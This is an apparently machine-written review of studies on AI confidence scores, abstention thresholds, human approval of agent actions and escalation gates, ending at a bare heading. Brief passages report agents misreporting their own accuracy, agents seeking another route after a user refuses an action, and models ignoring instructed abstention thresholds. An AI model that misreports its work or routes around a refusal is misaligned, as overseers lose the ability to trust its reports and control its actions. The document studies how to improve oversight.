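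The models were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3n, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Next and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, one of which reasons before answering. Their stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. But they also kept answering almost every question. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

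The table shows results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. A decision is consistent if it follows from the model's stated confidence. Scores are points per question divided by one plus the penalty, and a model that declined every question would score zero.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Consistent decisions | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied afterwards |
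|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues ignored the models' decisions and applied the right threshold to their stated confidence. All ten models scored better this way. The most extreme case was GPT-5-nano on GPQA. Its mean confidence was 68%, and its decisions matched its confidence only 0.5% of the time. Given that confidence, it should have declined nearly every question, but it answered nearly all of them.

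High consistency isn't necessarily good, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most consistent decisions in the table but the lowest scores. A model that is always nearly certain can answer everything and be consistent, even if it is usually wrong. The outside threshold couldn't correct poor estimates either. Even with it, none of the ten models beat a policy of declining every question on Humanity's Last Exam, so most of the improvement came from answering less.

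### A threshold inside or outside the model

Wang and colleagues stated the penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, stated the threshold itself. In the main test, Moon told 12 versions of small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, to abstain if their chance of being right was below 50%, 75% or 90%.

The wording of the prompt affected abstentions far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase led to slightly fewer abstentions. One model was inconsistent on up to 40% of the questions, for example abstaining at a low threshold but answering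 the same question at a higher one.

Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, at 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold still barely affected how often they declined to answer when they worked on questions themselves.

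Larger models may respond more to the threshold. Moon cites earlier studies in which they abstained more often as the threshold rose, though not in line with it. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the problem in current agents is uncertain.

Training didn't reliably solve this. Moon fine-tuned one of the models to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but over 90% when Moon added a request to keep replies to a few words. An overseer who relied on this model to escalate could lose nearly all escalations because of an unrelated instruction about style.

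A threshold applied by separate software avoids this kind of failure. When Moon recalibrated the models' estimates and applied the threshold outside the models, they answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the quality of the decisions depended on the recalibration. When the estimates were recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and used on another, applying a 75% threshold this way did worse than declining every question. Applying the threshold outside the agent makes decisions predictable, but the overseer has to keep the score accurate.

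### People who see a confidence score

People don't simply accept the confidence they are shown. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), volunteers identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments and people's income levels. They answered first, then saw what the researchers presented as an AI's answer and confidence. They could then revise their own answer, but did so only about half the time.

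Vodrahalli and colleagues used these responses to predict how people react to advice. They then exaggerated the displayed confidence to make the predicted final answers as accurate as possible, without changing the recommended answers. In a new experiment with British volunteers, those who saw the exaggerated figures ended up 8.5 percentage points more accurate on paintings and 1.7 points more accurate on cities than those who saw the original figures.

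The original figures were roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074, so an evaluator looking only at calibration would have preferred the display that led to worse decisions. Exaggeration helped because the advice was much more accurate than the volunteers. On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and the volunteers alone 64%. Exaggeration would do harm wherever the person knew better, and people who noticed it might start to discount it. Vodrahalli and colleagues say their method is not ready for practical use and acknowledge that it can mislead people.

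### Combining a calibrated score with one's own judgement

Calibrated scores may not be enough even for a perfectly attentive reviewer, because the reviewer has information that the scores don't include. Suppose a reviewer glances at 400 actions, sees the stated risk of each, and decides which to hold for a full check.

| Stated risk | Reviewer's first impression | Actions | Wrong actions | Share actually wrong |
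|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Looks fine | 160 | 4 | 2.5% |
| 10% | Looks suspicious | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| 30% | Looks fine | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 30% | Looks suspicious | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the actions in the first two rows are wrong and 30% of those in the last two. The reviewer's impression is also informative, because suspicious-looking actions are wrong 26% of the time and the others 17%. Yet actions that trigger both warnings are wrong less often than those that trigger only one. This could happen if the scorer and the reviewer both flag long but routine commands, while the dangerous ones contain something that only one of them detects.

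If an error is as bad as four checks, the risk threshold is 25%. The best rule is to hold the 140 actions with exactly one warning, for a total loss equivalent to 236 checks. No sensible reviewer would find this rule, because it lets actions with both warnings run. The best rule that never becomes less cautious as warnings increase is to hold every action with at least one warning, for a loss equivalent to 256 checks.

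*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that such cases exist for a wide range of costs. They can arise even if the score equals the true probability given everything the AI can see. The problem disappears if the score is aligned with the person's own confidence, meaning that the true risk never falls when the stated risk and the person's own estimate each stay the same or rise. Recalibrating the score separately for each level of the person's confidence is one way to achieve this. In the example, the display would show the figures in the last column, and the reviewer could simply follow them. But the software would have to ask for the reviewer's impression before showing a score, which would make every review longer.

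*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) later tested the idea with an online card game in which 703 participants guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile. They saw some of the pile, made a guess, saw the AI's confidence and could then change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the groups, but the researchers biased the visible cards so that its confidence was less aligned with the participants' own in one of those groups than in the other two.

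In the better-aligned groups, the share of participants who ended up with the best guess after not choosing it first was at least 15 percentage points higher. Recalibrating the AI to the participants' confidence cut the worst misalignment by nearly half but raised the share of best guesses by only about two points. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that alignment also makes it quicker to learn how best to combine the two kinds of confidence.

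Another difficulty is that the score can influence a person's own confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. The effect could persist after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were right reduced the effect, but reviewers of agent actions may rarely get such feedback, because some errors come to light much later or not at all.

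### Routing cases compared with displaying scores

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used the same confidence score both to choose which cases people should judge and to inform their judgements. The task was to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. An AI rater searched the web and assessed each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of assessments that agreed. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time.

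The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the people's vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so routing raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which may have inflated the gain slightly, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

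Showing people the score didn't work as well. Jain and colleagues showed different groups different parts of the AI's output for the same 280 sentences. Average accuracy clearly rose only when people saw search results with selected quotations and no verdict or confidence. This display helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. People who saw the verdict and the confidence did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, even though the AI's confidence was 62% or less in all of these cases. For people who saw only the verdict, the drop in accuracy was not statistically clear, but this doesn't prove that adding the confidence made things worse.

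When the people returned with more practice, their unaided accuracy on all sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The quotations no longer helped, and the full display with verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than having no help. Routing was still more accurate than either the AI or the people alone. So a score that works well in a gate may not help reviewers who see it, and a display that helps new reviewers needs testing again once they have experience.

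### What reviewers of agent actions need to see

The content of the approval prompt matters a great deal when people review agent actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions, half of them unsafe. Some unsafe actions looked harmless on their own. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file it had earlier filled with raw invoice data. None of the four prompts tested included a confidence score.

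| Approval prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance, although reviewers were also quicker with the summary.

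Half the actions in the experiment were unsafe, far more than a reviewer would normally see. If the share were 1% and people behaved the same way, replacing the short description with the summary would stop about 31 more unsafe actions per 10,000 actions reviewed. People would also refuse about 580 more safe actions and spend another 47 hours reviewing, or about an hour and a half for each additional unsafe action stopped. Using a score to select which actions to show them would reduce that time.

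More information can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged whether an agent's finished work was correct. According to Hossain and colleagues, an interface that helped people find errors faster also increased their false confidence.

### Too many prompts

The reviewers in these experiments saw a few dozen cases at most, but agents can produce hundreds of approval prompts in a session, and people respond by paying less attention or turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever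 the script contains.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. About 43% of users of the command-line version had created rules that let the agent run programs in a language such as Python without asking, which in practice allows almost any action. Even when a user refuses an action, Salerno and colleagues point out, agents look for another route, which may be unwelcome if the user objected to the goal and not only to the command.

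Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers also shows that a tired reviewer may add little to an automated check. People stopped only six of the 116 planted commands that the check missed, but 137 of the 937 that it had already blocked. In the fact-checking experiment, people improved the result because they did better than the AI on the cases that were hard for it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse on the commands that the check missed, so sending them its uncertain cases might have achieved little.

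The number of prompts should therefore affect the choice of threshold. With B-recalibrated, raising the gate's threshold from 5% to 20% cuts the number of prompts from 300 to 100, and the errors among them from 93 to 63. Suppose reviewers stop 80% of the errors they see when they get 100 prompts, but only 50% when they get 300. At the 20% threshold, they would then stop about 50 errors, compared with about 47 at the 5% threshold, while reviewing a third as many prompts. An evaluator has to measure how many errors reviewers catch at the number of prompts the gate will produce.

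### When the agent misreports

An agent that states its own confidence is giving evidence about itself that may be false. In a mild case from 2026, the fine-tuned Qwen model kept attributing its made-up accuracy to a hint that was no longer there. The calculation looked sound, so a reviewer who read only the explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

False reports do more damage if an evaluation also uses them as labels. Score C assigns a risk of 4.6% to 940 of the invented actions, because 43 of them are wrong. If an evaluator relied on the agent's reports and the agent described 33 of those errors as successes, the measured error rate would be 1.1%. Recalibration would then lower the stated risk to match, the ECE would be zero, and a gate set at 2% would let all 940 actions run. Every other measure calculated from those labels would also count the 33 errors as successes.

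The system built by Hossain and colleagues records the commands the agent issues and traces where each file's contents came from, rather than relying on the agent's account. If the record is incomplete, it returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. In a separate test without human reviewers, the system detected 89% of 120 violations. When it blocked both violations and unknown cases, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

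## Whether stepping in helps

Reviewers overlook errors, which is a reason to raise the risk threshold. They may also reject correct actions, and a warning may lead an agent to abandon an approach that would have worked. Even a gate that predicts errors well can therefore make results worse.

### A threshold for imperfect reviews

Let p be the probability that an action is wrong. Suppose that a review fixes a share r of wrong actions and spoils a share d of right ones, and that a spoiled action costs as much as an uncaught error. Letting the action run has an expected cost of p × c_w. Sending it to review costs

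c_l + p × (1 − r) × c_w + (1 − p) × d × c_w,

which covers the review itself, the errors that survive it and the right actions that it spoils. Review is the cheaper course when

p > (c_l/c_w + d) / (r + d).

If r is 1 and d is 0, this reduces to the original cost rule. With a cost ratio of 5%, an r of 60% and a d of 5%, the threshold rises from 5% to 15.4%. Most of the increase comes from the spoiled actions. If reviewers fixed 60% of errors and spoiled nothing, the threshold would be 8.3%.

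The table applies these rates to the three groups in B-recalibrated. An uncaught error still counts as much as 20 reviews.

| Risk | Reviews | Errors fixed | Right actions spoiled | Net gain, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 4.2 | 34.7 | −1,309 |
| 15% | 200 | 18.0 | 8.5 | −10 |
| 63% | 100 | 37.8 | 1.9 | +619 |

The middle group is no longer worth reviewing, but only by a small margin. Reviewing all 1,000 actions used to halve the total loss, from the equivalent of 2,000 reviews to 1,000. It now raises the loss from 2,000 to 2,700, because reviewers spoil 45 correct actions while fixing 60 wrong ones.

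The quality of the reviews also affects which score is best. With perfect reviews and a cost ratio of 5%, B-recalibrated saved the equivalent of 480 more reviews than C. With these imperfect reviews, C saved the equivalent of about two more than B-recalibrated. The adjusted threshold of 15.4% is just above the point where the two decision curves cross.

A spoiled action often does less harm than an uncaught error, since the agent may be able to try again. If it does a fifth as much harm, an evaluator can divide d by five in the formula. The threshold is then 9.8%, and the middle group is worth reviewing after all.

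Experiments with reviewers can measure both rates. In the test of approval prompts with 80 volunteers, those who saw a summary of the consequences stopped 76% of unsafe actions and refused 14% of safe ones. With a cost ratio of 5%, these rates give a threshold of 21% if a needless refusal is as bad as an unsafe action, and 10% if it is a fifth as bad.

### Recovery and disruption in agents

Automatic interventions can do much more damage than that. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether its run would fail. On new tasks the predictor had an AUROC of 0.94. Whenever it gave a failure probability above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The researchers tested both interventions with and without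 temperature scaling of the predictor, making four versions.

The benchmarks were HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GAIA and ALFWorld (simulated households). The table gives the range of success rates across the four versions.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without interventions | Success with interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
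| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotpotQA, MiniMax lost about 26 percentage points even in the best version. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld. It was statistically significant (p = 0.014) but smaller than four points, the smallest change the study could reliably detect.

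To explain the pattern, Vasudev and colleagues compare the outcome of each task with and without interventions. The recovery rate, r, is the share of failing tasks that succeed once the software intervenes. The disruption rate, d, is the share of successful tasks that then fail. If a share p of tasks fails without interventions, the success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d.

Interventions therefore help only if p is above d/(r + d). This is the adjusted threshold with a review cost of zero, applied to whole tasks instead of single actions. In one set of 100 HotpotQA tasks, Qwen failed 42 without interventions. With interventions, it recovered 7 of those 42 but failed 11 of the 58 it had got right. That makes r about 17% and d about 19%, so the interventions would have helped only if Qwen had failed more than 53% of the tasks without them.

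Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a pilot of about 50 tasks before switching interventions on. In their pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen failed 89% of the tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, below the failure rate, and they correctly predicted a gain. When an agent succeeds at only 11% of 50 tasks, there are very few successes for estimating d. But the prediction hardly depends on d in this case, because with those values of p and r, any disruption rate below 97% would still mean a gain. For an agent that usually succeeds, d matters far more and is easier to estimate.

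The published pooled counts for HotpotQA and GAIA conflict with the reported success rates. The counts are 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions for Qwen, and 58 and 13 for GLM, which would mean that success rose for both models. The success rates are probably the better evidence, and they leave little doubt that stepping in hurt MiniMax's performance.

On HotpotQA, the interventions harmed results only on questions that the agent would have answered correctly in its first step or two. One question asked which star of the TV series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. The agent could have answered correctly without searching, but the software intervened at once, so the agent started searching. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps before answering. For MiniMax, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

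Vasudev and colleagues conclude that how an agent responds to correction matters more than how accurately the software predicts failure. Their experiments support this only in part. They estimated that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would produce gains of 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA. For MiniMax, perfect prediction would have turned a loss of 26 points into a gain of 4. The low recovery rate limits the possible gain, but the loss came from intervening in runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

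The predictor may also have been less useful in live runs than its AUROC suggests. With Qwen on HotpotQA, the success rate was 51% when the predictor chose when to intervene and 49% when interventions were made at random at the same rate. A predictor can achieve a high AUROC partly by recognising hard tasks, which does not help it choose when to step in. Waiting until after the fifth step to intervene gave 53%, about as good as the predictor at its best threshold (54%), but below the 57% without interventions.

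Calibration had mixed effects. Temperature scaling reduced the predictor's expected calibration error (ECE) by 44% for Qwen and 58% for GLM, but by only 3% for MiniMax. It improved success in about half of the comparisons on HotpotQA, five of six on GAIA and one of six on ALFWorld. With the intervention threshold fixed at 60%, lower risk estimates lead to fewer interventions, and GLM's fell from 2.5 to 0.7 per task. Intervening less helps where most interventions do harm, but it means fewer recoveries where most runs are failing anyway.

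### Equal risk, different value

A pilot gives average values of r and d, which can settle whether to intervene at all. A gate has to decide case by case, and r and d may differ between cases with the same risk. The intervention value of a single action is

p × r × c_w − (1 − p) × d × c_w − c_l,

with r and d taken for that action. Suppose that half of the 200 invented actions with a 15% risk are short changes to a settings file, in which reviewers fix 90% of errors, and half are long scripts, in which they fix 30%. The average is still 60%, and d is still 5%. Reviewing the settings changes gains the equivalent of 85 reviews, while reviewing the scripts loses 95. On average the group was not worth reviewing, yet half of it is. The risk score cannot separate the halves.

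The difference is larger when an overseer can also abandon the task. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing the task to a stronger model subtracts 0.05. Two agents each have a 90% risk of failure. One is repeating the same mistaken command, and a stronger model would finish its task nine times out of ten. The other needs a server that has gone down and probably won't be back in time, whichever model has the task.

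| Agent's situation | Continue | Hand over | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a mistaken command | −0.80 | **0.75** | 0 |
| Waiting for a server | −0.80 | −0.85 | **0** |

Handing over is the best choice for the first agent and the worst for the second, but a gate that receives only the 90% figure has to treat them the same way.

### Replaying an agent to compare options

Intervention value cannot be measured from an ordinary log, because the log records only what happened after the option that was chosen. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) obtained the missing outcomes by replaying agents in a simulation. They ran an agent on a task, picked a point in the run, and repeated the recorded actions until the simulation reached exactly the same state. From there they tried every option: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting.

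In the main experiment, two small models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) worked on ALFWorld tasks. The expert was a planner built into the simulation, which could fail, for example after an irreversible mistake or when too few steps remained. Each run scored 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for quitting, minus 0.05 for a handover and 0.01 for each step. Regret was the average shortfall from the best of the three outcomes.

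Zhang and colleagues then trained predictors on 26 features of the run so far, such as the number of steps taken, the kind of action the agent proposed and its stated confidence. The agent continued, handed over or quit depending on where the predicted number fell relative to two thresholds. Only the quantity being predicted differed between predictors; the features, the type of predictor and the method for choosing thresholds stayed the same. The right-hand column comes from a separate set of runs with decision points spread across each run.

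| What the predictor learned to predict | Regret, main set | Regret, points spread across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| The result if the agent continues | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| The expert's result minus the agent's | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| The expert's result | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both results, as two numbers | 0.069 | 0.095 |

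Training the predictor on the expert's result instead of the agent's failure reduced regret from 0.513 to 0.094. The inputs were identical, so they already contained the information needed for a better decision, but training on failure had discarded it.

The intervention value is the expert's result minus the agent's. It did slightly worse than the expert's result alone because quitting is best only when both results are negative, and the difference doesn't show whether they are. A difference of 0.1 could mean the expert gets 0.9 and the agent 0.8, in which case the expert should take over, or that they get −0.7 and −0.8, in which case the agent should quit.

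The failure predictor was reasonably good, with an AUROC of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.06 in the standard version of the main experiment. But when the predicted risk was above 70%, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed together all along the scale. Even when Zhang and colleagues chose the predictor's thresholds using the test outcomes, which no real overseer would have, its regret was 0.275. A single number trained on the expert's outcomes had a regret of 0.229, with thresholds chosen without those test outcomes.

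Recalibration could not close this gap because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. For the agents' stated confidence, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.463 to 0.006 and the Brier score from 0.397 to 0.110, but regret stayed at 0.318 after Zhang and colleagues chose new thresholds. They calculated these figures on pooled data, so the 0.318 is not comparable with the regrets in the table. An evaluator who used the ECE or the Brier score would have reported a large improvement even though decisions were no better.

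Part of the result comes from the expert being strong. At the decision points spread across runs, handing over was the best choice 78% of the time, and always handing over had slightly lower regret (0.263) than the standard failure-based gate (0.286). Zhang and colleagues also tested weaker experts, and the advantage remained when the expert took random actions up to 40% of the time. When the expert took only two or three steps and then stopped, a single number trained on its outcomes did worse on average than the failure score, and only the pair of predictions did better. A reviewer who gives an agent a brief hint may be more like this expert than like one who finishes the task.

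### A test with a real stronger model

Zhang and colleagues then ran the gates live on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 in place of the planner. After every step, the gate could let the agent continue, hand the task over permanently, or quit. The value-based gate used the run's features directly instead of reducing them to one score.

| Policy | Success | Handed over | Quit | Average result |
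|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always continues | 24% | 0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 40% | 100% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Gate based on failure risk | 37% | 48% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Gate based on value | 45% | 35% | 28% | 0.020 |
| Quit at the first step | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.010 |

The value-based gate led to fewer handovers and more completed tasks than the failure-based gate. Its success rate was also higher than that of handing over every task, with about a third as many handovers. Its average result was better than the failure-based gate's in all six groups of runs.

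Abandoning every task immediately (last row) did better than the failure-based gate and only 0.03 worse than the value-based one, because the penalty for a failure equalled the reward for a success. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence interval for that 0.03. They also did not test a gate that could only continue or quit, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from stopping hopeless runs sooner.

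Their method also requires the ability to restore an earlier state exactly, which is easy in a simulated household but hard once an agent has sent an email or changed a live database. Collecting outcomes for both continuing and handing over took about twice as long as collecting them for continuing alone. In another experiment, with four options, Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of the improvement while trying only a quarter of the extra options, chosen where the predictor's uncertainty was highest.

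### When failure risk is enough

The gains were much smaller elsewhere. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the value-based gate reduced regret from 0.245 to 0.169. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, regret fell only from 0.423 to 0.394. On HotpotQA it fell from 0.436 to 0.417, a difference that could be due to chance. On these last two benchmarks, the intervention was to have the same model redo its answer with a tool. A second attempt by the same model may rarely help enough to justify making it, in which case no gate can reduce regret much by choosing when to request one.

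Zhang and colleagues recalculated the results as if every intervention produced the right answer. The advantage of the value-based gate grew from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. The weak intervention was probably the main obstacle on GSM8K, while on HotpotQA the failure score seems to have contained most of the information needed to decide whether to intervene.

Failure risk is also enough to decide when to intervene if interventions always succeed. In these tests, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one scored −0.5, and intervening subtracted 0.1. Intervening would then always yield 0.9, and continuing would yield 1 − 1.5p on average, where p is the true risk of failure. The best rule is to intervene whenever p exceeds 1/15, about 7%. Since no other information would improve that decision, the remaining advantage must have come from estimating or using the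 risk better.

The overseer can decide from failure risk alone if all cases with the same risk have the same best option. This holds for the original cost rule, which assumes perfect reviews and fixed costs. It also holds if r and d are below 1 but equal for every action, though the overseer then has to adjust the threshold. They can also vary, as long as they depend only on the risk. A separate estimate of intervention value becomes useful when some risky cases are fixable and others are not, and information available beforehand distinguishes them.

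### Errors that agents fix themselves

A wrong action does not always lead to a wrong result. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents and worked across several applications. They identified 1,403 errors, and the agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. That share ranged from 33% to 66% across four agents. In one run, an agent booking a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake, and reopened the airline's site.

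For errors of this kind, p in the cost rule should be the probability of a lasting error. If an action has a 10% risk of being wrong and agents fix 52% of such errors, the risk of a lasting error is 4.8%, so the action should run if the threshold is 5%. This does not apply to deleting the only copy of a file, and even a temporary error can do harm before the agent corrects it.

Stepping in too readily can also derail an agent that was doing well. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one of the mildest possible interventions, having an ALFWorld agent look around again. They continued each run from the same state both with and without the extra look. When the agent already had correct information, the look rescued 2 of 106 tasks and spoiled 6. When they had secretly given it an outdated description of its surroundings, the look rescued 17 and spoiled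 10, changing 27 outcomes for a net gain of seven.

The reason for the rescues is also unclear. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues had the agent look around but hid the results from it. The full intervention rescued ten tasks, and this version rescued eight of those ten.

They then trained a gate to estimate the chance of success with and without the extra look. Over 300 runs, success rose from 70.3% to 73.3%, with 11 tasks rescued and 2 spoiled. A gate that only detected faulty information, and intervened about as often, reached 72.3%. The one-point difference could be due to chance, so this experiment is much weaker evidence for predicting value instead of detecting errors than Zhang and colleagues' ALFWorld results.

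How an agent restarts after an alarm can matter more than the alarm itself. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped coding agents that seemed likely to fail and had the same model start again. They set the alarm loosely enough that it would also stop about a quarter of the runs that were going to succeed. Starting from scratch barely changed the success rate, from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new run could inspect the abandoned run's edits and choose whether to use them, success rose to 71.8%. The failure predictor and its alarms were the same in both cases, so no measure of the predictor could have revealed the difference. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such studies, treats recovery as part of the intervention and recommends measuring recovery and disruption on the same tasks.

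### Escalating to a costlier model

Escalation often means handing a case to a stronger model instead of a person. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a more expensive one takes over if the cheap model's confidence is low. Escalating improves the result only when the cheap model is wrong and the expensive one is right. If both are wrong, the money spent on the second model is wasted, and if only the cheap model is right, escalating replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

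Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, proves how this affects the value of a confidence score. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of the two models. Let AUROC₁ measure how well the cheap model's score separates its own right and wrong answers, and AUROC₂ how well the same score separates the costlier model's. Compared with escalating the same number of questions at random, the gain in accuracy, averaged over all escalation rates, is

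a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − 0.5).

The minus sign means that the gain shrinks as the score gets better at predicting the costlier model's errors. Suppose the cheaper model is right 70% of the time, the costlier one 85%, and AUROC₁ is 0.9. If the score only weakly predicts the costlier model's errors (AUROC₂ = 0.6), the average gain is 7.1 percentage points. If it predicts them as well as it predicts the cheaper model's (AUROC₂ = 0.9), the gain falls to 3.3 points. A score that predicts both models' errors this well mostly identifies hard questions, many of which are too hard for the costlier model as well.

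Bouchard tested this on five benchmarks with simulated scores, all with an AUROC₁ of 0.9. When the scores reflected only whether the cheap model was right, they beat random escalation by 3.2 to 5.7 points. When they reflected mainly how hard a question was for all the models, the gain shrank to at most 2.0 points, and on three benchmarks the scores did slightly worse than random escalation. A system can therefore escalate the wrong questions even when its scores have an AUROC₁ of 0.9.

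With real scores and a choice of eight models, cascades of two models were still 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. In an earlier version of the paper, Bouchard also tried choosing the model before either had answered. This beat the best cascade on four of the five benchmarks, perhaps because the cheap model's answer costs money even when the cascade discards it.

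Escalation is harder with agents because the stronger model takes over unfinished work. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a cheap model start on software repairs and switched to a stronger one partway through. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Approach | Claude models | GPT models |
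|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
| Strong model only | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 |
| Switch, passing on the full record | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Switch, passing on only the edited files | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Discard the work and restart with the strong model | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |

When the stronger model inherited all of the cheap model's work, it recovered less than half of the quality difference between them. For the Claude pair, restarting from scratch was cheaper and more successful. The stronger model did better when it saw the cheap model's edits but not its reasoning. On web research, by contrast, the stronger GPT model made good use of the searches it inherited and recovered 96% of the difference, but restarting still cost less.

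Ganz and colleagues fixed the switching points in advance, so they did not test whether a score could choose better moments. Lei and Huang (2026) tested this in *TACIT-Switch* without replaying every state. They ran a cheap model and a strong model once each on every training task. When only the strong model succeeded, another model read the cheap model's run and marked the range of steps in which a handover might still have helped. They used these ranges to train a gate that decides when to switch based on signs such as repeated or invalid actions. Switching with the gate solved 159 of 274 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 137 for switching at the best fixed step, at a similar cost. When the strong model continued from the marked steps, it often completed tasks that the cheap model had failed, but switching at nearby steps could work just as well.

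## Measuring the effect on real runs

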